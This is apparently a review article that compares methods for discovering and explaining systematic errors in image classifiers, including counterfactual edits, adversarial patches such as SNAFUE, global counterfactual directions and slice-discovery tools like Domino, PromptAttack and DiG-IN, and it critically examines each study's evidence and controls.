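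For natural faults, nobody has a complete list of the true groups. Johnson and colleagues found that how well a description fits a group's images doesn't predict whether the description is correct. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Plumb and colleagues explain how a coherent group can mislead. If a classifier correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as though the classifier always fails on such images.

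### Changing only the property

Even a well-confirmed difference in error rates is a correlation. For example, pale dogs might be photographed indoors more often, and the classifier might associate sofas with cats. The correlation would still help a developer predict where the classifier will fail, but adding more photos of pale dogs to the training set might not help if the sofas are causing the errors.

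The developer can separate the two explanations by editing the coat and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. Suppose darkening the coats corrects 15 of the 20 errors on pale dogs and 60 of the 80 errors on other dogs. The corrections on pale dogs would not be convincing evidence that pale coats caused those errors, because the rate is 75% in both groups. Darkening might add evidence for "dog" to any photograph, whatever caused the mistake.

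Trying to cause the error in correctly classified images is more informative. If lightening the coats in 200 correctly classified images of dark dogs makes the classifier label 30 of them as cats, and lightening the same area of background by the same amount does so for only 5, coat colour probably matters. The error rate should also rise as the coats get lighter, at least until they no longer look natural.

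The edit should follow a fixed rule or be made by a person with a photo editor, because an edit that uses the classifier's gradients may include the kind of invisible pattern that misled the developer in the first example. A generative model can change the dog's face or the background along with the coat, so people who haven't seen the classifier's predictions should check the edited images for changes to anything but the coat.

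Retraining also needs a comparison. If adding 500 images of pale dogs to the training set reduces the errors, the improvement may come from having 500 more images of dogs of any colour. To check this, the developer can train a second classifier with 500 randomly chosen dog images, and train each version several times to allow for chance. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse, so both classifiers also need testing on other kinds of images.

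## Which patterns have held up on new images?

A direct test of the hypothesis would take a classifier's natural errors, group the perturbations that correct them, and measure the error rate on new photographs that fit each group's description. One arXiv query for papers from 2025 onwards returned seven results, none of which reported such a test. The search did not cover older papers or the rest of the web, so such a study may exist.

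Researchers sometimes correct natural errors with small edits for other reasons. *RePair* (2026) covers systems that find pictures for a caption, or captions for a picture. When a system ranks a wrong picture highly, the method edits the picture as little as possible until it fits the caption, then trains the system on the edited and unedited versions as a pair. The edits supply training examples and aren't meant to reveal what several errors have in common.

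Other studies have tested parts of the procedure. Universal perturbations change labels on held-out images without predicting natural errors. Stock and Cisse tested their basketball pattern on matched pictures from the internet, but nobody did the same for the light-fur pattern. Several other studies start from altered images, as the hypothesis requires, but most test only one of the four meanings of "it generalises".

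### Young eagles, painted spoons and closed-toe sandals

Schrodi, Farid and colleagues came closest to the direct test in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. They edited photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified until the model classified them correctly. They then looked for patterns in the edits by eye, rather than by clustering them, and tested those patterns on new photographs.

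The edits come from a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. The method compresses the photograph into a latent code, adds noise to the code, and then removes the noise while steering towards the desired label and penalising distance from the original photograph.

Steering with the classifier's gradient alone gave blurry and unrealistic pictures, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter. In each small region of the code, the filter compares the classifier's gradient with the diffusion model's estimate of which changes would make the picture look more like a given class, such as a bald eagle. Where the two directions differ by more than a chosen angle (45 or 50 degrees for ImageNet), the filter sets the gradient to zero.

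This filter can hide faults because it tends to remove cues that the classifier relies on but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that the filter can't add features of its own. The filter also lowered the share of ImageNet images that reached the desired label from about 98% to 83% or 84%, depending on the diffusion model.

An earlier method, DVCE, has a worse problem because it relies on a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, to keep its pictures realistic. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the classifier under study and kept only the second one, the altered pictures looked much the same. An analyst who grouped DVCE's pictures would therefore have learned mostly about the second classifier.

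In the new method's edits, a young bald eagle that ResNet-50 had labelled "kite" gained a white head and tail, which these birds develop only with age. Other edits suggested that the classifier mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. Schrodi and colleagues then collected photographs with these properties from the internet, apparently 50 for each pattern. The intervals in the table assume that number:

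| Property | Error rate on new photographs | 95% interval | Fall in error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagle | 88% | 76–94% | 40 points |
| Painted wooden spoon | 74% | 60–84% | 32 points |
| Closed-toe sandal | 48% | 35–61% | 16 points |

These photographs were not used to find the patterns, and they are unaltered, so the test measures errors that occur without adversarial perturbations. A typical ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, which is far below the error rate for young eagles.

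The test has no comparison group of adult eagles, plain spoons and open-toed sandals from the same source. This hardly matters for the eagles, because we would doubt the pattern only if the classifier also failed on most adult eagles. It does matter for the sandals, because if ResNet-50 mislabelled 15 of 50 open-toed sandals, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1 to 37 percentage points, which includes zero.

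Schrodi and colleagues also don't say how many errors they edited before settling on these three patterns, or how they chose the internet pictures. Someone who already suspects that a classifier misclassifies young eagles may pick the most confusing pictures of them.

They retrained the network's last layer on ImageNet's training images plus half of the new photographs, then tested the network on the other half. The drops in the table correspond to ten, eight and four fewer errors out of 25. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole rose by about 0.2%.

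They did not train a second classifier with 25 ordinary pictures of each class for comparison. But ImageNet already has hundreds of training images per class, so 25 more ordinary ones would probably have changed little. The improvement on young eagles therefore probably came from training on pictures of young eagles. The classifier probably still misclassified nearly half of the test photographs.

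Schrodi and colleagues tested another pattern by changing only the suspected property. A network that classified faces by age seemed to associate glasses with being old, so they used a separate, text-driven image editor to add glasses to 50 photographs of young people and remove them from 50 photographs of older people. Adding glasses moved the network's output 7.6% towards "old", and removing them moved it 8.7% towards "young".

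The editor doesn't use the network's gradients, so a hidden adversarial pattern probably doesn't explain the shift. But the figures are average shifts in a score, and a shift of this size changes the label only for faces that were already close to the decision boundary. Testing a comparable edit, such as adding a hat, would have shown how much of the shift was due to glasses in particular.

### Patches that suggest natural objects

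Other studies use patches, which cover part of a photograph with something new. Patches are large and plainly visible, and the search for them isn't designed to minimize the size of the change, so results with them are only indirect evidence about what we could learn from comparing minimal perturbations.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, wanted patches that people could describe. They made them with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, by searching for a change δ to the generator's internal activations that minimises

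E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y)] + R

Here A inserts the patch into a photograph x at location l, after a random transformation t such as blurring or rotation. C is the classifier, and L is high when C gives the target class y a low probability. R discourages fine-grained static. E averages over photographs, transformations and locations, so the search favours a patch that works on many photographs of a class in many positions.

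In the main experiments, each patch covered a sixteenth of the image. The patches worked far better than pasting in shrunken photographs of the target class, which gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024.

A patch might still fool the classifier through a hidden pattern rather than through the shapes that people notice. To test this, Casper and colleagues replaced the patches with ordinary photographs of natural objects that resembled them. The patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they tried a traffic light. In one image, adding the traffic light changed the classifier's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. Adding a blue object could also change the label "Indian elephant" to "African elephant".

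Replacing the patch with an ordinary photograph of a traffic light tests the person's description of the patch, which applying the original patch to more photographs would not do. Nobody has optimised the traffic light photograph against the classifier, so if it has the same effect as the patch, the coloured circles probably matter.

We can't tell from the published examples how often this works. Casper and colleagues present four such attacks. They tried at most ten natural patches for three of them, but set no such limit for the fourth, which aimed to get traffic lights classified as flies. For each attack they show the six photographs, out of 50, on which the target's probability rose most, and they give average probabilities only for those six. The pasted object could have failed on the other 44. Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

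They also tested whether the synthetic patches work in photographs of real objects. They made another 100 patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine household objects. Across the 90 photographs, the classifier gave the target class an average probability of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32. This was more than half of the patches' average effect on digital images, but it varied widely between photographs.

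Patches computed on a collection of other networks transferred less reliably to a ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable minority gave the target class an average probability above 0.1. So several networks share some of these weaknesses, but a developer can't assume that they share any particular one.

### SNAFUE

Looking at patches and guessing which objects they resemble is slow, and people may see what they expect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). For a source class such as "bee" and a target class such as "fly", it proceeds as follows:

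1. Make ten synthetic patches that push photographs of the source class towards the target label.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate patches, nearly all of them natural images, through the classifier and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural patches whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to those of any synthetic patch, leaving out any natural patch for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely labels.
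4. Paste each of the 300 at random locations into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Casper and colleagues first tried SNAFUE on nine copy-and-paste attacks that people had designed by hand in earlier work. It found successful natural patches for all nine, and in most cases these had features similar to those of the original patches. The researchers left out the attempt to turn traffic lights into flies because its examples had failed to produce the intended label.

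They then ran a much larger search. They paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with an item of clothing as the source and a vehicle or other traffic object as the target. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that received the target label with the patch, minus the share that received it without:

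| Patches | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| SNAFUE, all ten patches per similar pair | 6.9% |
| SNAFUE, best patch per similar pair | 19.3% |
| Control: pieces cut from images of the target class | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, all ten patches per unrelated pair | 0.1% |

The figure for the best patches is 963 out of 5,000, which the paper gives as 19.5%. For the unrelated pairs, only one patch out of 1,000 reached 50%.

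The control patches succeeded more often than SNAFUE's, but they showed parts of the target object. If we paste part of a fly onto a photograph of a bee, "fly" is a defensible label for the result. SNAFUE excludes patches that the classifier associates with the target. The comparison therefore shows that SNAFUE's natural features are less effective than parts of the target object, as we might expect.

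A more useful control would select the best ten from 300 random natural patches that don't resemble the target, in the same way. Some of these would succeed too, since the classes are easy to confuse and a patch can hide the part of the object that distinguishes them. Without this control, we can't tell how much the synthetic patches helped the search.

The success rates are probably also too high because Casper and colleagues appear to have used the same 50 photographs to choose the best patches and to score them. For example, suppose 300 patches each work on 40% of a class's photographs, independently of one another. If we try them all on 50 photographs and keep the ten with the highest success rates, those ten will average about 55% on the 50 photographs but 40% on new ones. Casper and colleagues could have avoided this by choosing the patches on half of the photographs and scoring them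 on the other half.

For all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, at least one natural patch produced the target label on at least one photograph. This is a lenient test, because with ten patches and 50 photographs it requires only one success in 500 combinations.

Many of the patches are easy to describe. Patches showing cats make the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children make it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. They attribute other errors, such as the label "killer whale" when a patch shows black-and-white birds, to how the network represents images.

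These failures might also occur in natural photographs. But a pasted cat has sharp edges, may be the wrong size and can cover part of the envelope, so the classifier might behave differently on a photograph of a cat sitting beside an envelope.

### One direction for a whole dataset

Patches come from a search over many photographs, but Sobieski and Biecek found their Global Counterfactual Directions from a single image and then applied them to others. They encoded the image as a short latent code, typically 512 numbers, and made many random changes to it. For each changed code, they generated a picture and recorded the classifier's score and how different the picture looked from the original. They then trained a small network to predict both quantities from the code and took the direction from its gradient.

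To alter another image, the method reuses this direction from the first image, adding a multiple of it to the new image's code. For each new image, it uses the classifier to test a range of multiples and keeps the one that best combines a changed label with a small visible difference.

On photographs of faces, a single direction flipped between 96.0% and 97.5% of a classifier's decisions about age or smiling. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. Almost none of the images in these tests had been used to find the directions, so the perturbations clearly work on new images.

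It is much less clear that the directions represent a pattern someone could describe. The direction for age changed the skin and mouth of one woman, but mainly the upper lips of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. An analyst who saw only the men would describe the direction differently from one who saw only the woman.

The starting image also affects which features the direction changes. When the researchers repeated the search for age from five different images, the flip rate barely varied, averaging 96.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the five directions changed skin, eyes and chins in different ways. Analysts who start from different images could therefore each find a direction that works on nearly every face, yet reach different conclusions about what the classifier relies on.

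Sobieski and Biecek also computed further directions at right angles to one another. For smiling, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions. Choosing the most suitable of 12 other directions for each image flipped 94.1%. Some directions flipped few decisions, so moving far in just any direction is not enough. But because so many different directions work, a developer can't tell from a high flip rate which one explains the classifier's mistakes.

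The experiments apply the directions to the classifiers' decisions in general and don't test whether any direction predicts natural errors.

### Retraining on generated counterexamples

If a classifier's errors come from relying on the wrong cue, training it to ignore that cue should remove them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious signals. A Clever Hans classifier likewise gets right answers by using an irrelevant cue.

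For example, blond men are rare in a collection of celebrity photographs, so a classifier may treat being male as evidence against "blond". If we alter a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier no longer labels the person blond, the result may be a blond man. A teacher, either a person or another program, labels the altered picture "blond" because the hair is still blond. The method then adds the picture to the training data with that label and retrains the classifier. It can repeat these steps several times.

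Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the irrelevant cue, and averaged the four results. A classifier that goes entirely by the cue gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50% even if the groups it gets wrong are very rare. The table gives this average before and after retraining, along with the best result from the rival methods:

| Task | Irrelevant cue | Before | After | Best rival |
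|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Being male or female | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer cells | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The researchers planted the first two cues and strengthened the correlations in the next two by choosing which images to include. The follicle images, from a study of how chemicals affect rats, are closer to what a developer would meet in practice. Of the 1,507 images, 82% fit the rule that small follicles are at an early stage and large ones are growing. Biologists distinguish the stages by the cells around the egg, so a classifier that relies on size will misclassify the other 18%.

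These accuracies are better evidence than Defuse's repair results that retraining can remove errors on real pictures. They were measured on the datasets' own groups of images, whereas Defuse's results came largely from images made by its generator.

Part of the improvement came from information that a developer wouldn't normally have, because the teacher in most of the experiments was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Anyone who has such data could train a new classifier on it. The competing methods also had an advantage, because they were given perfect labels for the irrelevant cue. Bender and colleagues also found that their method raised accuracy when the training data contained no planted correlation, so some of the gain must come from other information from the teacher.

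A control experiment replaced the teacher's decisions with random ones to check that the teacher's judgement mattered, and the classifier for squares fell to chance level. A human teacher improved the same classifier in a version of the task with a weaker correlation. Random labels would damage almost any training set, so the random teacher is a weak test of whether the altered images themselves helped.

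Changing the method that generates the images is a better test of this. The table gives the accuracy before retraining and after retraining with each of four methods:

| Task | Before | SCE | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Cancer cells | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

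The choice of method matters a great deal. SCE, which gave the main results, was the only method that improved the cancer classifier. A developer who used ACE and saw no improvement would have been wrong to conclude that the hospital's influence was not causing errors, because the altered images might never have shown that influence.

The gains were also smaller with UNI, a large network already trained on medical slides. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.6% with one way of adapting it to the cancer task, and from 70.6% to 75.2% with another.

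In these experiments, the teacher judges one altered image at a time, and nobody groups the changes into patterns. The researchers had also identified the irrelevant cues, including follicle size, beforehand. The experiments therefore show that removing a known cause can remove errors, but not how a developer would discover an unknown one.

### From single images to directions

A newer method from some of the same researchers gets closer to finding patterns. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that methods that use one direction per classifier, including Global Counterfactual Directions, tend to change correlated properties together. An edit towards "blond" might alter hair colour, makeup and apparent gender at once, so we can't tell which one changed the label.

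They start instead from a list of directions, each of which ideally represents one property. In one experiment, they used 6,144 directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from CLIP's image representations. They edited photographs along these directions, checked which edits changed the real classifier's label, and ranked the directions by the number of label changes. An edit counted only if it also changed the intended property.

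The classifier in this experiment distinguished freight cars from passenger cars on railways, using features from DINOv3, a large recent vision model. Rail tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti ranked below directions that changed the car itself. Other researchers had already reported graffiti, but not tracks, as a misleading cue for freight cars. Finding graffiti again with a different method gives some support to both their finding and this one.

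After one round of retraining to remove the classifier's reliance on tracks, average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which is about a fifth fewer errors. The absolute change is small, partly because the classifier already made few errors. We would want to compare it with the variation between repeated training runs before treating the reliance on tracks as an important fault.

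The edited pictures also showed that "tracks", the automatic description of the direction, was too broad. The direction corresponded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails elsewhere in the picture. A developer who collected photographs with any visible rails would have tested the wrong pattern.

This approach needs no clustering because its directions exist before anyone examines the classifier, but it can miss a fault that matches none of them. It also ranks directions by how many labels they flip, not by natural errors.

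### Themes in two privacy datasets

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, did group changes that flip labels, but they grouped descriptions of the changes in words. They studied classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or public. Their method, DeX, works on each correctly classified private photograph as follows:

1. One model writes a description of the photograph, and another reduces it to short tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment".
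2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags.
3. It subtracts each combination's direction from the numerical representation of the photograph and checks whether the label changes to "public".
4. Among the combinations that change the label, it looks for those that give a confident new label while keeping the representation similar to the original, and selects three that differ from one another.

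Baia and Cavallaro then clustered the selected descriptions from two datasets, PrivacyAlert and VISPR. In PrivacyAlert, most of the themes concerned nudity, sex and intimate moments. The themes in VISPR were more varied and included documents, cars with visible number plates and personal belongings such as smartphones. The researchers conclude that PrivacyAlert has a strong thematic bias.

DeX found at least one combination of tags that changed the label for 99.43% of the private photographs in PrivacyAlert and 92% in VISPR. However, it gets many attempts at each photograph, since ten tags give 175 combinations of up to three. When Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random changes per photograph instead, at least one produced the label "public" with a confidence of 0.5 or more for 22% of the photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. At a confidence of 0.7, the figures fell to 3% and 26%. The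 tags therefore matter, but a changed label in VISPR is fairly weak evidence about any one tag unless the classifier assigns the new label with high confidence.

The themes also depend on what the tagging models detect. For some group photographs, the description mentioned people but the tags left them out. If the classifier treats any visible person as a sign of privacy, DeX can't identify this from those photographs. The researchers add that other clustering settings might give different themes.

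Nobody has tested these clusters on held-out images. The themes differ between the datasets, which is useful to know when deciding what data to collect, but this doesn't show that either classifier makes more mistakes on a particular theme. The study also includes no attempt to reduce the bias.

The clusters suggest a test on a second dataset, VISPR. If PrivacyAlert contains few private documents, a classifier trained on it should mislabel the passports and identity cards in VISPR more often than VISPR's other private images. The two datasets sometimes label similar content differently, so people would first have to relabel the test images by a single standard.

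## What do perturbations add to methods that find errors without them?

A developer can look for systematic errors without computing perturbations. Some methods sort labelled photographs into groups, some generate pictures from text descriptions, and others steer an image generator towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Each kind of method would return something different for a classifier that labels pale dogs "cat".

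### Domino

Slice discovery methods search a set of labelled images for groups, or "slices", that share a property and on which the classifier does badly. Most of them compare images by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar images get similar lists. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method that later studies often use for comparison:

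1. Run the labelled images through CLIP and record their embeddings.
2. Fit a mixture model that sorts all the images, including the correctly classified ones, into groups with similar embeddings, true labels and predicted labels.
3. Average the embeddings in each group and subtract the average embedding of the group's most common class.
4. Compare the result with CLIP's embeddings of thousands of phrases and return the closest phrase as a description.

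In the second step, an exponent γ sets how much the labels count relative to the embeddings. Suppose a pale dog that the classifier labelled "cat" could belong to either of two groups of dogs. The classifier labels 90% of group A and 10% of group B "cat", but the dog's embedding is 20 times as likely in group B as in group A. If the groups are otherwise alike, the odds of A to B are 9^γ to 20. The probability that the dog belongs to A is then 31% if γ is 1, and 80% if γ is 2.

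Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset and a classifier that did worse on at least one known group. These groups were rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the classifier might have learned. Domino identified the known groups in only 36% of the settings, though this was still 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of fault.

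One of their comparisons, which kept the clustering the same and changed only the embeddings, may be relevant to perturbations. For classifiers trained on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained on images alone. With either one, the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the known group was nearly 15 percentage points higher than with the activations of the classifier under test. The gap between CLIP and these activations was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a correlated feature also has to represent it.

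Perturbations also get their information from the classifier, so they might be better at revealing shortcuts than at revealing rare groups that the classifier barely distinguishes. The experiment didn't include them, however.

An even simpler method, sorting images only by their true and predicted labels, outperformed Domino's mixture model at finding errors caused by correlations. If one shortcut causes most of the mistakes, looking through every dog image misclassified as "cat" may be enough to find it.

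For the pale dogs, Domino might return a group of photographs with the phrase "white dog". It might also split them by breed or room, since CLIP's embeddings reflect those as well. Domino uses the classifier's predictions but not the image features that led to them, so it could return the same group of white dogs in snow whether the coats or the snow caused the errors. It would also miss the errors on pale dogs if the labelled set contained none.

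### PromptAttack

Labelled photographs of rare groups are often hard to get. PromptAttack, the method of Metzen and colleagues, avoids the need for them by generating its own test images:

1. List the properties that could matter, such as viewpoint, colour and background, with possible values for each.
2. Choose a set of combinations in which every possible trio of values from three different properties appears at least once.
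3. Turn each combination into a text prompt and generate 16 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.
4. Run the classifier on the images and record the median probability of the correct class, or of a particular wrong one.
5. Rank the combinations by this median, which a few badly drawn images hardly affect.

In an experiment on minivans, five properties gave 18,720 combinations. The three longest lists had 15, 13 and 6 values, so covering every combination of values for any three properties takes at least 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 prompts. Metzen and colleagues used 1,230, over 90% fewer than testing all 18,720, but the search could miss a fault that appears only when four properties have particular values.

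They also ran a controlled test with planted faults, using classifiers built from CLIP that distinguish cars from trucks by comparing each image with short texts. They added texts such as "An image of a red car", which made each classifier tend to mistake cars for trucks when the cars had a particular combination of colour, background and body type. They chose 20 of the 100 possible combinations at random and planted a fault for each in a separate classifier.

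With version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion and at least 16 images per subgroup, PromptAttack ranked the faulty subgroups almost perfectly. It did much worse with two later versions, apparently because the car's colour also appeared in the background.

The planted faults involved exactly the properties that PromptAttack varied, so the test shows that the method can pick the right subgroup from a list, but not that it can find a fault nobody thought to list. Metzen and colleagues also used this test to choose the settings, so the best result probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

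Naming the properties in the prompt does help cover rare subgroups. When Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from the plain prompt "An image of a car.", at least one of the 100 subgroups made up less than 0.01% of the images. With the properties included, every subgroup made up more than 0.5%.

One of the strongest faults in ImageNet classifiers involved generated images of small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of them "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, did so for only 1%. A vision transformer made the same mistake on 300 of 1,000 images, although changing any one property alone didn't mislead it.

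Metzen and colleagues then found 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 labelled eight of them "snowplow" and ConvNeXt-B labelled six. The fault therefore seems to occur in real photographs too, but the researchers did not compare these results with results for other minivans from the same source. The generated images were also a poor guide to how the two networks compare, since ConvNeXt-B's error rate was 1% on the generated images and 38% on the photographs.

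A prompt is easy to read, but it may not describe the generated image. In these experiments, "lightning" usually produced a well-lit scene, and prompts for people in the background often produced images without any.

For the pale dogs, a developer who listed coat colour might find "white dog on a pale sofa" near the top of the ranking. Comparing this with "black dog on a pale sofa" would nearly isolate the effect of the coat. But if the white leaked into the background, the developer couldn't separate pale coats from pale surroundings, a distinction that Bennette and colleagues' examples left unclear. If nobody listed coat colour, PromptAttack could find the fault only by accident.

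### DiG-IN

Lists of properties limit the search to faults that people can anticipate. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, instead let two classifiers guide the generator:

1. Start Stable Diffusion from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by a class name.
2. Generate a picture and measure how much more confident one classifier is than the other that it shows this class.
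3. Use the gradients of this difference to adjust the noise and the numerical form of the prompt.
4. Repeat for 15 rounds, so that the classifiers increasingly disagree.

One study compared CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP labelled a waffle "waffle iron", a stone bridge "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name.

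To check these errors, Augustin and colleagues searched a large web collection for matching photographs. They found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors. The ConvNeXt also misclassified some waffle photographs, so that error was less specific to CLIP. They give no error rates for the photographs they found, but they report that CLIP labels 14% of ImageNet's "viaduct" validation images "steel arch bridge", about 7 images out of 50.

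Next, Augustin and colleagues used the same generator to alter some of these misclassified bridges until CLIP labelled them "viaduct". The results suggest that CLIP distinguishes the two classes by the shape of the arch. The disagreement between the classifiers showed which kind of picture CLIP gets wrong, and the corrections added a possible explanation. But this explanation comes from a few displayed examples, and they didn't test whether arch shape predicts errors on other photographs.

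The corrections also depend on which parts of the image the method can easily change. It penalises changes to the background much more than changes to the object, so it would tend to darken a pale dog even if a pale sofa had caused the error. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues protected the object and let the background change. Adding or removing sand around a fiddler crab then greatly changed the classifier's confidence. A developer could run both versions on the pale dogs to see which needs the smaller change.

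To discover the pale dogs, the developer would start from "a photograph of a dog" and search for pictures that a second classifier labels "dog" and the faulty one doesn't. The second classifier must not have the same fault. If both had learned from photographs without black cats, both might label a pale dog "cat", and nothing would steer the search toward one. The search would output individual pictures, so someone would still have to notice that the dogs were pale.

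### Do people describe the groups correctly?

Johnson and colleagues' participants gave more correct descriptions of Domino's groups than of random errors. On average, they thought their description matched 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino group, compared with 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. They also rated both methods' groups as easier to describe than random errors.

PlaneSpot's groups therefore seemed just as clear as Domino's, but didn't lead to significantly more correct descriptions than random errors did. A developer who judged the two methods by how sensible their groups looked would have missed this difference.

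Neither Varshney and colleagues, who clustered changes, nor Slack and colleagues, who clustered altered images, tested people's descriptions in this way. In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, people preferred DiG-IN's altered images in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%. They also rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's images as realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. But participants were asked about the quality of the images, not where the classifier would fail next.

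### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Domino's test settings have become a common benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 publicly available ones to compare a new method with Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. The new method was the most precise for all three types of fault, and Domino usually came second. Slice discovery methods work so differently that comparing them is still difficult, which is why *HiBug2* (2025) calls for a standard benchmark.

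Several newer methods use vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. In *GH-ESD*, language models generate descriptions of possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. However, it measures this trend in many small windows of the data and uses only the steepest result, so a description could pass by chance.

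The accompanying benchmark contains 42 weaknesses that experts identified in systems that detect or outline objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these weaknesses. For object detection, an average of 73% of the method's top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best rival. But the researchers replaced every prediction outside the known weaknesses with the correct answer, which removed the scattered mistakes that a method would have to ignore in practice.

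The method for image classifiers in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) embeds the test images, subtracts the average embedding of each image's class, and clusters the results. A vision-language model then describes a collage from each cluster in five words, with the most important first. For the pale dogs, these words might include "white" and "fluffy".

The subtraction is meant to shift attention from the main object to its surroundings. It can bring together images from different classes with similar surroundings, such as dogs and cats in snow, but it leaves the differences between dogs unchanged because it subtracts the same average from every dog. Grouping across classes is useful when one cause affects several of them. In such cases, perturbations often group by class instead.

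In medicine, written records can help name the groups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines images with reports or patient data to audit a classifier without access to its internals. The method searches for properties, such as the angle of an X-ray, that raise the error rate within a class.

*CB-SLICE* is closer to grouping perturbations. It works on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then choose a label using only those predictions. The method proceeds as follows:

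1. For each misclassified image, set each concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measure how much the label probabilities change.
2. Weight each change by the probability that the network had given to that value of the concept, and keep the concepts with the largest average effects for each class.
3. Cluster the errors by the network's predictions for these concepts.
4. Describe each cluster by the concepts whose alteration would most change which cluster an image belongs to.

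The weighting can hide confident mistakes. If the network assigns a 95% probability to a dark dog having a pale coat, the change that corrects this gets a weight of only 0.05. The method also assumes that errors come from mispredicted concepts. A network might correctly predict that a dog has a pale coat but misclassify it because it has learned to classify pale animals as cats. The clustering could find such dogs anyway, since they would share the prediction "pale coat".

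According to the paper, CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods. It changes concepts to decide what matters, but clusters the original predictions rather than the changes. It also requires a particular type of network, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to an ordinary classifier.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares the three main alternatives with grouping the perturbations that correct errors:

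| | Domino | PromptAttack | DiG-IN's search for disagreement | Grouped correcting perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to identify the errors |
| Access to the classifier | Predictions | Class probabilities | Gradients, plus a second classifier | Gradients, or only labels with a slower attack |
| Failures absent from the dataset | Cannot find them | Can find them if someone lists the property | Can find them if the generator can draw them and the classifiers disagree | Cannot find them without generated images |
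| Output | Photographs and a phrase | A text prompt and generated images | Individual generated images | Often static, but sometimes a visible edit |
| Evidence about cause | A property that errors share | The effect of changing one property, if the generator changes nothing else | A picture that one classifier gets wrong | A change that is enough to correct the error |

Perturbations have no clear advantage in the first four rows. They need labelled errors, as Domino needs labelled images, and their output is usually harder to read. Adversarial Distance, which ranks images by perturbation size relative to confidence, can choose images before anyone has labelled them, but it doesn't group them.

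The best argument for perturbations is that they could separate errors that look alike but have different causes. Suppose a classifier labels two white dogs in snow "cat", one because of its coat and the other because of the snow. Domino would probably group them together, because they look alike and have the same labels. Perturbations could separate them if the smallest realistic change that corrects the label is darkening the coat for one dog and removing the snow for the other.

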